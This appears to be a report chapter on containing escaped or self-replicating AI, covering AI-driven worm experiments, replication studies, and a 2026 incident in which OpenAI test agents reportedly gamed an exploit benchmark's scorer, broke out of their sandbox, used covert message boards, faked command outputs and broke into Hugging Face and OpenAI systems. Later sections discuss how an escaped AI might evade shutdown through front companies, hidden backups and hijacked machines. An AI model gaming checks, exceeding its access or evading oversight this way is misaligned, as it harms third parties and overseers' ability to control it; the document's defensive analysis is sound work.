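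Publishing a fix can also make matters worse until it reaches users, because it can show attackers where the flaw is. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported on an experiment with Firefox security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet included in an update. GLM-5.3 used the fixes to build working exploits for six releases of Firefox, for roughly $1,000 each. The exploits required only one click from a victim.

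Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, is more optimistic about open models because defenders can use them too. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the 2026 break-in, and he argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI calls this overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. He says a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Delangue's example doesn't really answer that objection, since Hugging Face is an AI company with staff who can deploy a new model during an attack. Most hospitals would need someone to build the defence for them and help them install it.

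Developers can allow more time for preparation by delaying a release. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks may be enough to improve safeguards, although anyone with the weights can remove them. Most organisations need much longer than that to patch their computers.

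A leak of a frontier model would take away even that choice. Attackers would have the model as soon as defenders did, or earlier if someone stole it before its release.

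## AI-driven worms in the laboratory: a test of patching

In June 2026, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues showed in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* that a freely available AI model could drive a worm that works out a different attack for each machine. WannaCry and Conficker could use only the methods programmed into them. The researchers let their worm spread through an isolated network for a week at a time. If such a worm got loose with its own copy of the model, it would be an escaped AI, so the experiment helps to show whether patching could contain one.

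### A model that travels with the worm

The worm ran on an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single data-centre graphics processor (GPU) with 80 gigabytes of memory. Guan and colleagues didn't train it further. Earlier evaluations had rated models of this size too weak for serious hacking because they repeated failed attempts and wrote faulty code. The harness made up for much of this weakness. It divided each attack into stages, kept notes on what the model had found out, made the model abandon approaches that kept failing and looked up technical information when the model needed it.

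To spread, the worm had to find a weakness in a machine, gain administrator access and install a working copy of itself. The copy then looked for new targets. Most computers can't run a model of this size, so copies on those machines sent their prompts to a machine that could. The worm had no central server for police to take over, as they did with Emotet.

The test network imitated a company network, with 33 virtual machines acting as servers, workstations and small devices such as cameras and printers. The researchers planted at least one weakness in each machine. Some weaknesses were documented software flaws, including the one that EternalBlue exploits. Others, such as default passwords and careless settings, have no ready-made exploit, so the worm had to work out an attack from what it found on the machine.

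### Seven days on the network

The researchers ran the experiment 15 times, each time starting from one infected machine and letting the worm run for seven days without human help.

| Stage | Average per run | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses identified | 31.3 | 82% of attempts |
| Machines exploited | 23.1 | 44% of attempts |
| Machines with a working copy | 20.4 | 88% of exploited machines |

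By the end of the week, copies were running on 62% of the machines on average. The longest chain in a typical run was five generations, and in two runs it reached seven.

Most attempts to break in failed, but the worm could try again, and each attempt took a somewhat different approach. If every attempt had an independent 44% chance of success, at least one of three would succeed 82% of the time (1 − 0.56³). The actual targets varied in difficulty, and the worm failed to break into some of them all week. In two-thirds of the failed break-ins, the model had chosen a suitable attack but made mistakes in the code. Such mistakes should become less common as small models get better at programming.

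### Why closing one hole is no longer enough

A worm with one fixed exploit cannot infect a machine that lacks the flaw it targets. Some worms carry several exploits, but these are chosen in advance, so defenders can study a captured copy and patch every flaw it exploits. A worm that devises its attacks on arrival has no fixed set of exploits to patch against. If a patch blocks one approach, the worm can look for a forgotten password or another unpatched program on the same machine.

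Suppose every machine starts with the same five flaws, and owners patch each flaw on 90% of machines, independently of the others. A worm that can use only one of the flaws can infect 10% of machines, while a worm that can use any of the five can infect 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The table extends this to other numbers of flaws and assumes, as in the EternalBlue example, that each infected machine would infect five others if nobody had patched.

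| Flaws the worm can use | Machines with at least one still open | New infections per infected machine | Patching of each flaw needed to stop the worm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.5 | 80% |
| 5 | 41% | 2.0 | 95.6% |
| 10 | 65% | 3.3 | 97.8% |
| 20 | 88% | 4.4 | 98.9% |

With 20 flaws, owners who miss one patch in fifty leave a third of machines open, which is enough to keep the worm spreading. The calculation overstates the risk in one respect, since missing patches tend to cluster on neglected machines, leaving more of the others fully protected. Each patch still removes one route in, and a machine with no usable weakness is safe from even an adaptive worm.

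Guan and colleagues tested patching only indirectly, because nobody repaired any machine while the worm was spreading. Their evidence is the variety of weaknesses that a single worm exploited. Averaged over the machines of each type, it succeeded in 52% of attempts on documented flaws and 55% of attempts on other weaknesses, such as weak passwords and incorrect settings. Software updates don't fix weaknesses of the second type, so they would offer only partial protection.

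### Flaws newer than the model

A model's training data end on a certain date, so its weights contain nothing about flaws found later. Three of the test machines had flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after that date. The worm gained full control of them in 41 of 67 attempts, or 61%.

| Flaw | Where it is | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Marimo | A program for writing and running Python code | 13 of 27 |
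| Copy Fail | The Linux kernel | 13 of 23 |
| Dirty Frag | The Linux kernel | 15 of 17 |

The worm did not discover these flaws. For the two Linux flaws, the researchers supplied a document of public exploit instructions, which the model had to make work on the target machine. Both Linux flaws help only an intruder who already has some access. The result shows that an old model can use new attacks if somebody publishes them and the worm can obtain the text. The worm doesn't need an update from its creators to do this, as a conventional worm would.

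An AI-driven worm would shorten the time in which a late patch is still useful. Guan and colleagues think such a worm could start exploiting a new flaw within hours of disclosure, while the organisations in Verizon's study took a median of 43 days to patch one completely. Human attackers are already fast, and somebody exploited the Marimo flaw within ten hours of its disclosure. A worm could also reach more targets at once, because copies already inside thousands of networks could all try the new flaw on the same day.

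Prompt patching wouldn't always have helped. Someone published an exploit for Dirty Frag before most versions of Linux had a patch. Until a patch arrives, an owner has to disable the affected feature or isolate the machine.

### What the test made easier

Every machine on the network was vulnerable, ran no antivirus or other defensive software, and could connect directly to every other machine. In a real company, the worm would have to find vulnerable machines among well-protected ones, and barriers within the network would put many of them out of reach. So the 62% figure measures how well the worm exploited weaknesses once it reached them, and is weak evidence of how far it would spread in a well-run company.

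The worm was also slow, taking about five days to reach half of the 33 machines, because each target required hundreds of calls to the model. By comparison, WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers within days. At first the number of infected machines grew by a roughly constant amount each day, whereas a conventional worm typically spreads exponentially. One likely reason is that new copies of the worm did not add computing power in this test.

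In the main experiments, the worm's model ran on 30 GPUs outside the test network, shared by all 15 runs, even after the worm had taken over machines meant to represent GPU servers. Guan and colleagues separately tested whether the worm could set up the model on such servers, using real GPUs and giving it the administrator logins. It got a copy of the model running in 22 of 32 attempts. When it failed, it could usually still install a copy of itself that relied on a model elsewhere. The researchers thus demonstrated each part of a self-sustaining worm, but not a complete run in which the worm supplied its own computing power.

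Other choices also made the worm weaker. For example, the researchers gave it no means of hiding, and it left obvious traces. Several times, the model rewrote the worm's code after failed attempts, sometimes to get around security controls on the machine, though nobody had told it to improve itself. The researchers therefore enforced containment from outside the virtual machines, where the worm had no access.

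### Two other replication experiments

As recently as 2025, the leading models could not do all of this. Black, Stickland and colleagues tested five of them on RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks covering skills such as obtaining computing power and copying model weights. They concluded that none posed a credible threat of self-replication, though the models succeeded at many of the component tasks and were improving quickly.

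In May 2026 the research group Palisade Research published *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, which describes an agent that had to find a flaw in a web application, obtain login details and start a working copy of itself on the machine it had entered. The open-weight model Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 6% to 19% of attempts, depending on the type of flaw. The smaller, newer Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33% while running on a single GPU. A successful copy could then attack another machine.

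Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts, up from about 5% for Opus 4 a year earlier, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. But Opus had no access to its own weights, which stay on Anthropic's servers, so it installed Qwen. The 81% therefore measures skill at hacking and installation, not whether Opus could escape or whether Qwen, a much weaker model, could do as well on the next machine.

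Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* points out that the targets were deliberately vulnerable. Experts told the site they worried more about criminals using such agents than about AI getting out of control. Every test began with an instruction to hack and copy, so the experiment measured whether the agents could replicate, not whether they would do so without being told to. Palisade's public simulator projects 13,000 copies of the Opus agent within twelve hours. According to the blog Live in the Future, Palisade presented this figure as an upper limit under ideal conditions, not a forecast.

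Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026) studied much cheaper hardware in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*. They asked whether AI could spread among household devices such as television boxes and smart ovens. They found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 could replicate from start to finish in a simplified test. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to combine them.

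华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, reports that the test required GLM-5.2 to spread among eight emulated Android devices that accepted commands without a login. It took over all eight in four of five runs and seven in the other. It installed Llama 3.1-8B on them, a model small enough for modest hardware but presumably too weak to continue the spread by itself. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) adds that the researchers had removed some security steps.

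| | Guan and colleagues | Palisade Research | Zhou and Freeman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model doing the work | A 2025 open model on one GPU | Open Qwen models, or closed models such as Opus 4.6 | GLM-5.2 |
| Model it installed | Its own, in a separate test | Qwen | Llama 3.1-8B |
| Targets | 33 machines with varied weaknesses | Machines with one of four types of web flaw | Eight emulated Android devices |
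| Result | Copies on 62% of machines after a week | 6–33% of attempts for Qwen, 81% for Opus 4.6 | All eight devices in four of five runs |

Household devices have very little computing power. In a separate demonstration, the Anthropic researchers manually set up a 26-billion-parameter model to run across fifteen connected $55 television boxes. It produced 0.39 tokens (short pieces of text) per second. At that rate, if breaking into a device took 300 calls to the model of 500 tokens each, the fifteen boxes would need about four and a half days. That fits Zhou and Freeman's estimate that such a worm would take days to double in number.

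The worm could still become very large. A criminal botnet called Kimwolf infected more than two million devices at its peak, mostly of this kind. According to 华尔街见闻, that many devices could host about 133,000 copies of the model, although the copies' combined output would only match that of about 40 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips. Patching would do little to protect the devices, because many cheap boxes never receive security updates.

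The copies could also learn from one another without retraining. When agents running a 9-billion-parameter model passed on notes about what had gone wrong, their success rate at getting a model running on unfamiliar hardware rose from 45% in the first generation to between 61% and 84% in later ones. Letting the small model consult Claude Opus 4.8 didn't help, because the small model couldn't formulate useful questions.

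Zhou and Freeman expected that if small models kept improving at their past rate, they would match GLM-5.2's result by the end of 2026, and that worms carrying their own small model might be possible soon after. They extrapolated from a simplified test, and real devices may be harder targets.

### Defences that don't depend on one patch

These worms spread slowly, which gives defenders time to notice them. Guan and colleagues suggest watching for signs of an automated intruder, such as attempts to use the same password on machine after machine. A stealthier worm could hide some of this, but the transfer of its model would be harder to hide, because the model takes up several gigabytes even when compressed. A television box that suddenly sends that much data should be conspicuous. However, a worm that relied on a model running elsewhere wouldn't have to send one to every machine.

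Guan and colleagues also recommend that organisations use AI to attack their own networks and fix what it finds. They want tools that automatically check whether a patch works, because owners sometimes delay patching for fear of breaking something. Removing unneeded programs helps too, because it leaves fewer flaws to patch.

The other proposals would limit how far the worm could spread after breaking in. Dividing a network into segments reduces the number of machines an infected one can reach. "Zero trust" means checking every request for access, even from inside the network, so that taking over one machine doesn't automatically give access to others.

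Such barriers can stop a worm without fixing any flaws. Suppose each infected office computer infects, on average, 0.6 other computers and 0.5 devices such as printers, and each infected device infects 0.6 other devices and 0.5 computers. The worm would die out in either group alone, but it spreads when the groups are connected because each infection leads to 1.1 more. If a barrier between the groups cuts both 0.5 figures to 0.1, the total falls to 0.7 and the worm dies out.

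In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) makes a similar calculation for malicious instructions that pass between AI agents. Its numbers are invented but plausible, and they show the growth factor falling from 1.09 to 0.38 when the agents are isolated and limited in what they can store. Unlike patches, these barriers work against attacks nobody has thought of yet, provided the worm can't break through them.

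### A hardened network

The worms in these experiments mostly used weaknesses that defenders knew about or could have found. A much more capable model may find new ones. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on a simulated company network built to be harder to break into. According to the abstract of the full paper, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network's design had gone through a security review, and nobody had planted a way in.

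Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the test network in all 12 of its runs. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. A second OpenAI model also succeeded in every completed run, but an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. Eight months before, in April, a model completed the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network for the first time.

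This test was also simplified in important ways. No security team was watching, and a setup error gave the models a head start. The institute also switched off the models' safeguards, so the result is a poor guide to what customers can do with the public versions. Switching them off does make the result more relevant to a leak, because anyone with a model's weights can remove its safeguards.

The test only required the models to break in, not to copy themselves. GPT-6.2 Astra is also closed, so a worm couldn't carry it unless the weights leaked. In the institute's July comparison, open models were four to seven months behind in hacking. If that lag holds, a model with similar skill could be free to download by mid-2027, though it might be far too large for most machines a worm infects.

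The result is a serious problem for patching, because an owner can install every available update and still be compromised by an attacker that finds a flaw nobody knew about. To prevent this, defenders would have to find and patch such flaws before the attacker found them.

### Finding and fixing flaws with AI

Defenders have the same models and often get them earlier. Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from general release in April 2026. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the model can find more than ten thousand vulnerabilities in systems previously thought to be highly secure.

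But finding flaws faster means more patches to install, and installing them was already the bottleneck. AI could help owners test them, though it can't do much for a device whose maker has gone out of business or never set up a way to deliver updates.

Formal verification can keep some flaws out of software in the first place, which would be better than patching them later. A programmer states a property that the software must have and writes a mathematical proof that it does, and a computer checks each step. The proof covers every input within its stated limits, while testing can try only some of the possible inputs. Writing proofs by hand is extremely slow. For example, verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. AI that writes the proofs could make the method practical for much more software.

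EternalBlue exploited a memory error in Windows file-sharing code. A proof that the code had no such errors would have ruled out that flaw and others of the same type, including any that spies were keeping secret. Even an adaptive worm that searched the verified code for new flaws would find none of that type. In the terms of the earlier table, verification shortens the list of usable flaws, which patching each flaw on more machines can't do.

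But a proof covers only the property the programmer stated. A company can build a product from verified components and then ship it with a default password. Guan and colleagues' worm succeeded about as often against weaknesses of that general kind as against documented flaws.

Verified software also has to reach the machines. AI may allow a large software company to find, fix and even rule out flaws faster than attackers can exploit them, especially in programs that update automatically. But the owner of a $55 television box will probably keep using the software it came with until the box breaks.

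## The 2026 Hugging Face break-in: stopping agents that still ran on their developer's computers

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts many open-weight models. Nobody had told them to attack a real company. Hugging Face locked them out of its systems on 13 July. Six days later OpenAI began shutting down the test runs, which ended the agents' attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI could shut them down because the models were running on its computers.

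### An exam with impossible questions

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a working attack. To pass, an agent has to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it has broken into a practice system. OpenAI switched off the filters that normally block hacking because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. It ran the test in a sandbox, an environment meant to be cut off from the internet, but the agents could still reach Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software packages.

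Some ExploitGym tasks probably can't be done as intended. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Agents given such tasks looked for other ways to pass and found they could leave notes for one another in Artifactory. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% were among the 198.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest account of what the agents did next. METR, an independent AI evaluator, worked at OpenAI for six days with a researcher from Redwood Research. It found that about 1,200 agents had used the unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of them ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

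In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described the agents as going after the test's solutions. METR concluded that they were mostly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and expected the scorer to reject flags obtained by cheating, and they broke into Hugging Face largely to get around that check. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check, so the agents could have submitted the flags they calculated.

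METR's account of the agents' motives is less certain than its account of their actions. The transcripts were so long that METR had to rely on AI to read most of them, and it caught the AI making mistakes.

### A fix that lasted two days

OpenAI had an early chance to stop this on 27 June, when a monitoring tool flagged suspicious network activity. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run.

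A week later the agents overloaded and crashed Artifactory. This time the responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the flaw the agents had used. A rebuilt copy, without the old messages, came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. Less than 47 hours later, at 00:06 on 8 July, agents reached the internet through the rebuilt copy by exploiting a different, previously unknown flaw. The laboratory worms had also shown they could try another way in, but here the defender was a leading AI company that had just repaired the system.

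Deleting the messages didn't get rid of the message board either. By the end of 8 July, agents had built a new one by writing messages in folder names. The research model had been in training while the earlier board existed, and OpenAI later found that training had rewarded using improvised channels like this. The habit was therefore stored in the model's weights, where repairs to Artifactory could not remove it.

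On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online. Agents combined these with flaws in how Hugging Face processed datasets, and by the next afternoon they were running their own commands on its servers. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of connected servers).

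The damage could have been worse. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents, most of which failed (Fortune, 2026). Adrien Carreira, who worked on the company's technical account of the break-in, said that whenever the agents sent a destructive command to Hugging Face's cloud systems, they used a mode that only simulates the result.

### Two endings, six days apart

The attack on Hugging Face lost most of its strength before anyone deliberately stopped it. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at the same moment, including all eleven that METR identified as the main coordinators. METR doesn't know why, but thinks an outside process probably killed them. OpenAI's report offers no explanation.

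Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI-assisted monitoring system detected the intrusion. The company revoked and replaced the affected credentials, closed the flaws and rebuilt the compromised servers. It also contacted Modal, a cloud company, to have the agents shut out of a customer's machine they had been using as a base.

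Some of the remaining agents noticed that their credentials had stopped working. One decided to wait, and another reported to the board that its route no longer worked. Revoking the credentials therefore ended the intrusion, but by then far fewer agents were attacking than two days earlier. Nobody knows whether 700 agents with their coordinators still running would have found another way in.

When Hugging Face's investigators asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack logs, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. So the company used GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own servers. It estimates that the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

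When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, it didn't know whose model was responsible, and OpenAI still didn't know that its own agents were. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its data had been affected. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts how OpenAI found out on 20 July. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so because the intruder had used them.

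By then the agents had done a great deal to OpenAI itself, most of it on 19 July, after the alarm had gone off.

| Time on 19 July (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity |
| 14:43 | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 secrets, including some belonging to the monitoring tool |
| 15:59 | Agents take full control of a server in OpenAI's cloud |
| 16:48 | An agent creates a new administrator account |
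| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |

The agents took over the server through a publicly known Linux flaw that OpenAI had not yet patched on that machine. On 13 July, agents had stolen the key that Artifactory used to sign administrator logins and left material from the theft in Artifactory's storage. Six days later, agents running on a different OpenAI model found that material and used it to make themselves a valid login, which let them regain control of Artifactory.

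Someone who steals a signing key can use it to make new logins, so revoking one login achieves little and the defender has to replace the key itself. Shutting down the agents that stole the key would not have been enough either, because they had left it where others could find it.

### What each step achieved

By shutting down the runs, OpenAI took away the hardware the agents were running on, which a developer can do only while it controls that hardware. This was a different mechanism from revocation, patching or obsolescence. The full response combined several mechanisms, none of which dealt with the whole problem.

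| Step | Mechanism | What it left behind |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI rebuilds Artifactory (5–6 July) | Revocation and patching | Other flaws, and the model's habits |
| Many runs stop for unknown reasons (12 July) | Halt, apparently unplanned | Agents that still had access |
| Hugging Face locks the agents out (13 July) | Revocation and patching | Copied data, and agents still active at OpenAI |
| OpenAI stops the test (19–20 July) | Halt | Accounts, files and stolen keys |
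| OpenAI cleans up its own and outside systems (from 20 July) | Removal | Any copies that other people had made |

During the clean-up, responders disabled 311 Artifactory repositories used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, all on 20 July alone. OpenAI also reported the flaws in Artifactory to its maker, JFrog. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) says the release notes for the repaired version credit OpenAI with reporting eight flaws.

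Outside OpenAI, the agents had used four accounts on four online services without permission. They relayed traffic through one, stored data on another, and only read from the other two. They had also put a small program on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new orders every five seconds. Like Conficker, it would have kept running after the agents were gone, with nobody to send it orders. OpenAI could not delete it by halting the agents, so Hugging Face had to.

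No step could undo the copying. The agents downloaded four private code repositories from Hugging Face and a 731-megabyte file of private test material. One agent encrypted a private archive, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public page. This leak was in one respect easier to deal with than most, because much of the data ended up with a known company that was willing to cooperate. But anyone could have downloaded the files that agents placed on public pages.

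Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with the public models and datasets on its site. If they had, users might have downloaded the altered files and spread them further.

### Did any weights leave OpenAI?

The halt was final only if no copy of the weights was running elsewhere, for example on a rented server. Hugging Face's measures would still have worked against such a copy, because a revoked credential fails wherever the agent using it runs.

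Sourbut, writing in October 2026, distinguishes breaking out of containment from a full escape. The agents broke out of containment on 8 July, when they reached the internet from the sandbox, and broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. A full escape would have required a model to run from its own weights beyond OpenAI's control. Machines at Hugging Face and Modal ran the agents' commands, but the models choosing those commands were on OpenAI's servers. As far as anyone has reported, the agents got their traffic and programs out, but not the models' weights.

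There is fairly good evidence that no model weights left the developer's computers. OpenAI's fairly detailed list of what the agents took doesn't include any weights. METR traced a random sample of messages on the board and concluded that well over 95% of the relevant activity came from agents whose transcripts it had, so an unknown copy is unlikely to have taken part. The agents' main aim was also to pass a test, and copying themselves to another computer would not have helped with that.

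However, OpenAI's report does not state outright that no weights left the company's systems. METR can't settle the question, because its investigation did not cover the extent of the security breach or anything after 13 July. The agents had their widest access to OpenAI's infrastructure on 19 July, so the public account of that day comes from OpenAI, which had help from CrowdStrike and other advisers. A direct statement about the weights, supported by network records, would be more convincing than any of the indirect evidence.

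By 23 July OpenAI had shut down all work involving that family of research models and locked down their weights, though on 29 July it found and shut down one more version. It moved the files to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. These steps make a later theft harder, but they would not have affected a copy that had left on 19 July.

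### Tests that reached real targets at other companies

Starting in July 2026, Anthropic also disclosed that agents it was testing had attacked real systems, but its incidents seem to have involved much less of a breakout. In *The Rise of Rogue AI Agents*, Simonnet counts four organisations with such cases and attributes those at two of them, apparently Anthropic and Meta, to an internet connection left open. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) objected to calling Anthropic's agents rogue, since they "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". Closing a connection is easier than fixing an unknown flaw. But neither company noticed its own incidents at the time, and a halt is of little use once the runs have finished. According to Simonnet, the incidents came to light through a later review of 141,000 test runs and a warning from a testing partner.

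Fortune reports another case, at the UK AI Security Institute, in which agents running on Anthropic's Mythos model created fake profiles, attacked service providers and then wiped the evidence. When an agent hides its tracks, its operators have less time to stop it, even if they can shut it down instantly.

### A halt within 35 seconds

OpenAI has since made it quicker to stop its models. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. OpenAI's August report had already set out when staff should give such an order. Automated monitors read the models' written reasoning and are meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something serious. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI was also working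 on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responded.

On 19 July, the runs were halted five and a half hours after the alert. If OpenAI had met these targets that day, the runs would have stopped by about 13:05, before the agents read the 956 secrets or took over the server. OpenAI also believes its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

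The rule about when to stop is probably more important than the 35 seconds. On 27 June the staff had an alert, had traced it to the right test and chose to let it continue, so a faster switch would have made no difference. The new rule requires them to pause unless they can show that the alarm is false, which is a much better default when the agents may be moving faster than the investigation. It will also interrupt a lot of harmless research, so its success depends on whether staff keep following it after many false alarms.

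Monitoring also depends on records that the agents can't alter. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which agents had replaced the real output of a command with a fake one. OpenAI said that none of the tampering it observed had affected the logs its monitors see, which is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the two are describing different records. The fakes that METR found were small and obvious tests, and the agents made little effort to disguise their reasoning. Future agents may be more careful. OpenAI's halt system also has to be out of the agents' reach, which is a concern because they obtained credentials belonging to one of OpenAI's monitoring tools.

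Even a perfect halt system would stop only what runs on computers that OpenAI controls.

| Target | Would a central halt at OpenAI stop it? |
|---|---|
| An agent in an OpenAI test | Yes |
| An agent that has broken into another company but still runs at OpenAI | Yes |
| A program the agent left on another company's server | No, though it may get no further orders |
| Credentials or data the agent has published | No |
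| A copy of the weights running on outside hardware | No |

A kill-switch law, such as the proposed AI Kill Switch Act, might force a company to stop a system it would rather keep running. That could be valuable, since a developer may hesitate to shut down a model that earns money or is months into its training. But an order to OpenAI would not stop a copy on somebody else's server, which the company has no means of shutting down. The authorities would have to find that server and deal with its owner or the companies that supply it.

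## Cutting off an escaped AI: accounts, money and hardware

The developer of an escaped AI can't halt it, but others may be able to cut it off. They include the owner of the chips it runs on, whoever pays for electricity in the building where those chips are kept, and any bank or cloud company the AI depends on.

### What the AI needs from others

| Need | Who could withdraw it | What the AI might use instead |
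|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Cloud companies, data-centre owners, owners of hijacked machines | Another provider, chips bought through a front company, newly hijacked machines |
| Electricity | Power companies, owners of the building | Machines somewhere else |
| Network access | Internet providers | Another provider, a mobile or satellite link |
| Money | Banks, card companies, cryptocurrency exchanges | New accounts, stolen cards, cryptocurrency it holds itself |
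| Accounts | The company that runs each service | New accounts, stolen logins |
| People's cooperation | The people themselves, or police who arrest them | Other recruits, including people it deceives |

An escaped AI that loses its accounts, money or hardware can often use one of the others to make up for the loss. For example, it can buy computing power if it has money, and it needs little money if it can hijack computers. But it can't run without computing power, which is why so many proposals concern chips. Cutting off electricity or network access works on almost any AI, but it also cuts off everyone else in the building or region.

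A stored copy of an escaped AI needs only a disk. *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, a forum post, argues that even restarting every cloud provider's machines would not eradicate the AI, because it could lie dormant on private computers or somebody could download the model and launch it again. Cutting off an AI's resources can therefore stop it from acting, but doesn't recall its stored copies.

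### An AI on rented servers

According to the forum post, an escaped AI that fits on a single GPU would have to open an account with a cloud company, pay for a virtual machine, install its weights there and start the program to copy itself. The post uses a hypothetical GPU price of $1 an hour and discusses whether the AI could keep earning that much.

Say this AI earns $1.50 an hour from freelance programming or fraud, which leaves a profit of $12 a day. If a new copy costs $120 to set up, mostly for a false identity and a deposit, each copy can pay for another every ten days. Cloud companies find each copy and close its account after T days on average. Before that happens, the copy starts this many others:

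R = (daily profit × T) / (cost of a new copy) = 12T / 120 = T / 10

As with a worm, the number of copies shrinks if R is below 1, so the companies must close accounts within ten days on average. Other measures would give them more time.

| Measure | Daily profit | Cost of a new copy | Accounts must close within |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other measures | $12 | $120 | 10 days |
| Banks block half the profit | $6 | $120 | 20 days |
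| Identity checks triple the set-up cost | $12 | $360 | 30 days |
| Both | $6 | $360 | 60 days |

The amounts are invented, but they show that several imperfect measures can work together, so no single company has to catch every copy. The calculation is less reassuring if some copies are much better hidden than others, because those will survive and pay for new copies.

Closing the account is easy if somebody has identified the AI and the company is willing to act. Members of an online forum discussed what would happen if somebody told Amazon that an escaped model was running on its cloud service. One thought Amazon's administrators would take a complaint that a paying customer was an escaped AI less seriously than a complaint that a customer wasn't paying. Another expected little difficulty, because Amazon could drop a customer that was hacking people or damaging its reputation, and Visa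 and Mastercard could put pressure on Amazon if it hesitated. That commenter also suggested using copyright law to have the servers seized, since the developer had probably trained the model on copyrighted material, but said a lawyer would have to judge whether this could work.

A careful AI could make the decision to cut it off harder by paying its bills and breaking no obvious rules. It might also act through a company, and one participant cited a legal argument that an American company can operate without any human owner. Others replied that a dangerous AI would not rely on Amazon alone but would keep backups on ordinary computers or with human helpers. Amazon can probably stop an AI that it has found, but finding one is harder because a customer who rents GPUs to run a language model looks much like any AI start-up.

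A frontier model would be easier to notice than a model that runs on a single rented chip, because it needs many more chips. In the forum exchanges collected in *All of Hjalmar_Wijk's Comments + Replies*, Wijk, a researcher at METR, gives the example of a model of about ten terabytes, which would need some 20 servers with eight Nvidia H100 chips each. At $1 per chip per hour, renting those 160 chips would cost $3,840 a day.

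The servers could be in different places, each holding part of the model and passing its results to the next. In Wijk's example that takes about 32 kilobytes for every token, so a connection carrying one gigabyte a second could handle roughly 30,000 tokens a second. Wijk halved that figure to be realistic and judged that such a connection would probably be just good enough. An AI could then spread itself over several smaller rentals, but it would depend on all of them at once.

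### An AI on hijacked machines

An AI on hijacked computers has no rental account to close and no bills to pay. The computers' owners unknowingly supply the electricity and internet connection. Once they find out about the AI, they can remove it from their machines. Internet providers can warn or disconnect the owners, and police can seek permission to delete the AI remotely.

The record of such clean-ups is poor. Conficker infections declined slowly even though nobody was controlling the worm, and an escaped AI could reinfect machines as people cleaned them. It also probably wouldn't delete itself on a command from the police the way PlugX did.

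The AI's need for computing power gives defenders a better target. In the laboratory, worm copies on ordinary machines had to send their prompts to a machine that could run the model. Suppose an AI has hijacked 10,000 computers, of which 50 have a suitable GPU. If defenders disconnect those 50, the other 9,950 still contain an unwanted program but have no model to direct it. Those 50 should also be easier to find, since each would handle requests from about 200 others.

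The AI could respond by passing the requests through other hijacked machines to hide where they end up, or by renting GPUs with stolen money. It could also use stolen logins for a commercial AI service, but the company running the service could then cut it off. Pooling weak devices, like the television boxes in Anthropic's demonstration, would avoid the need for GPUs, but the AI would run much more slowly.

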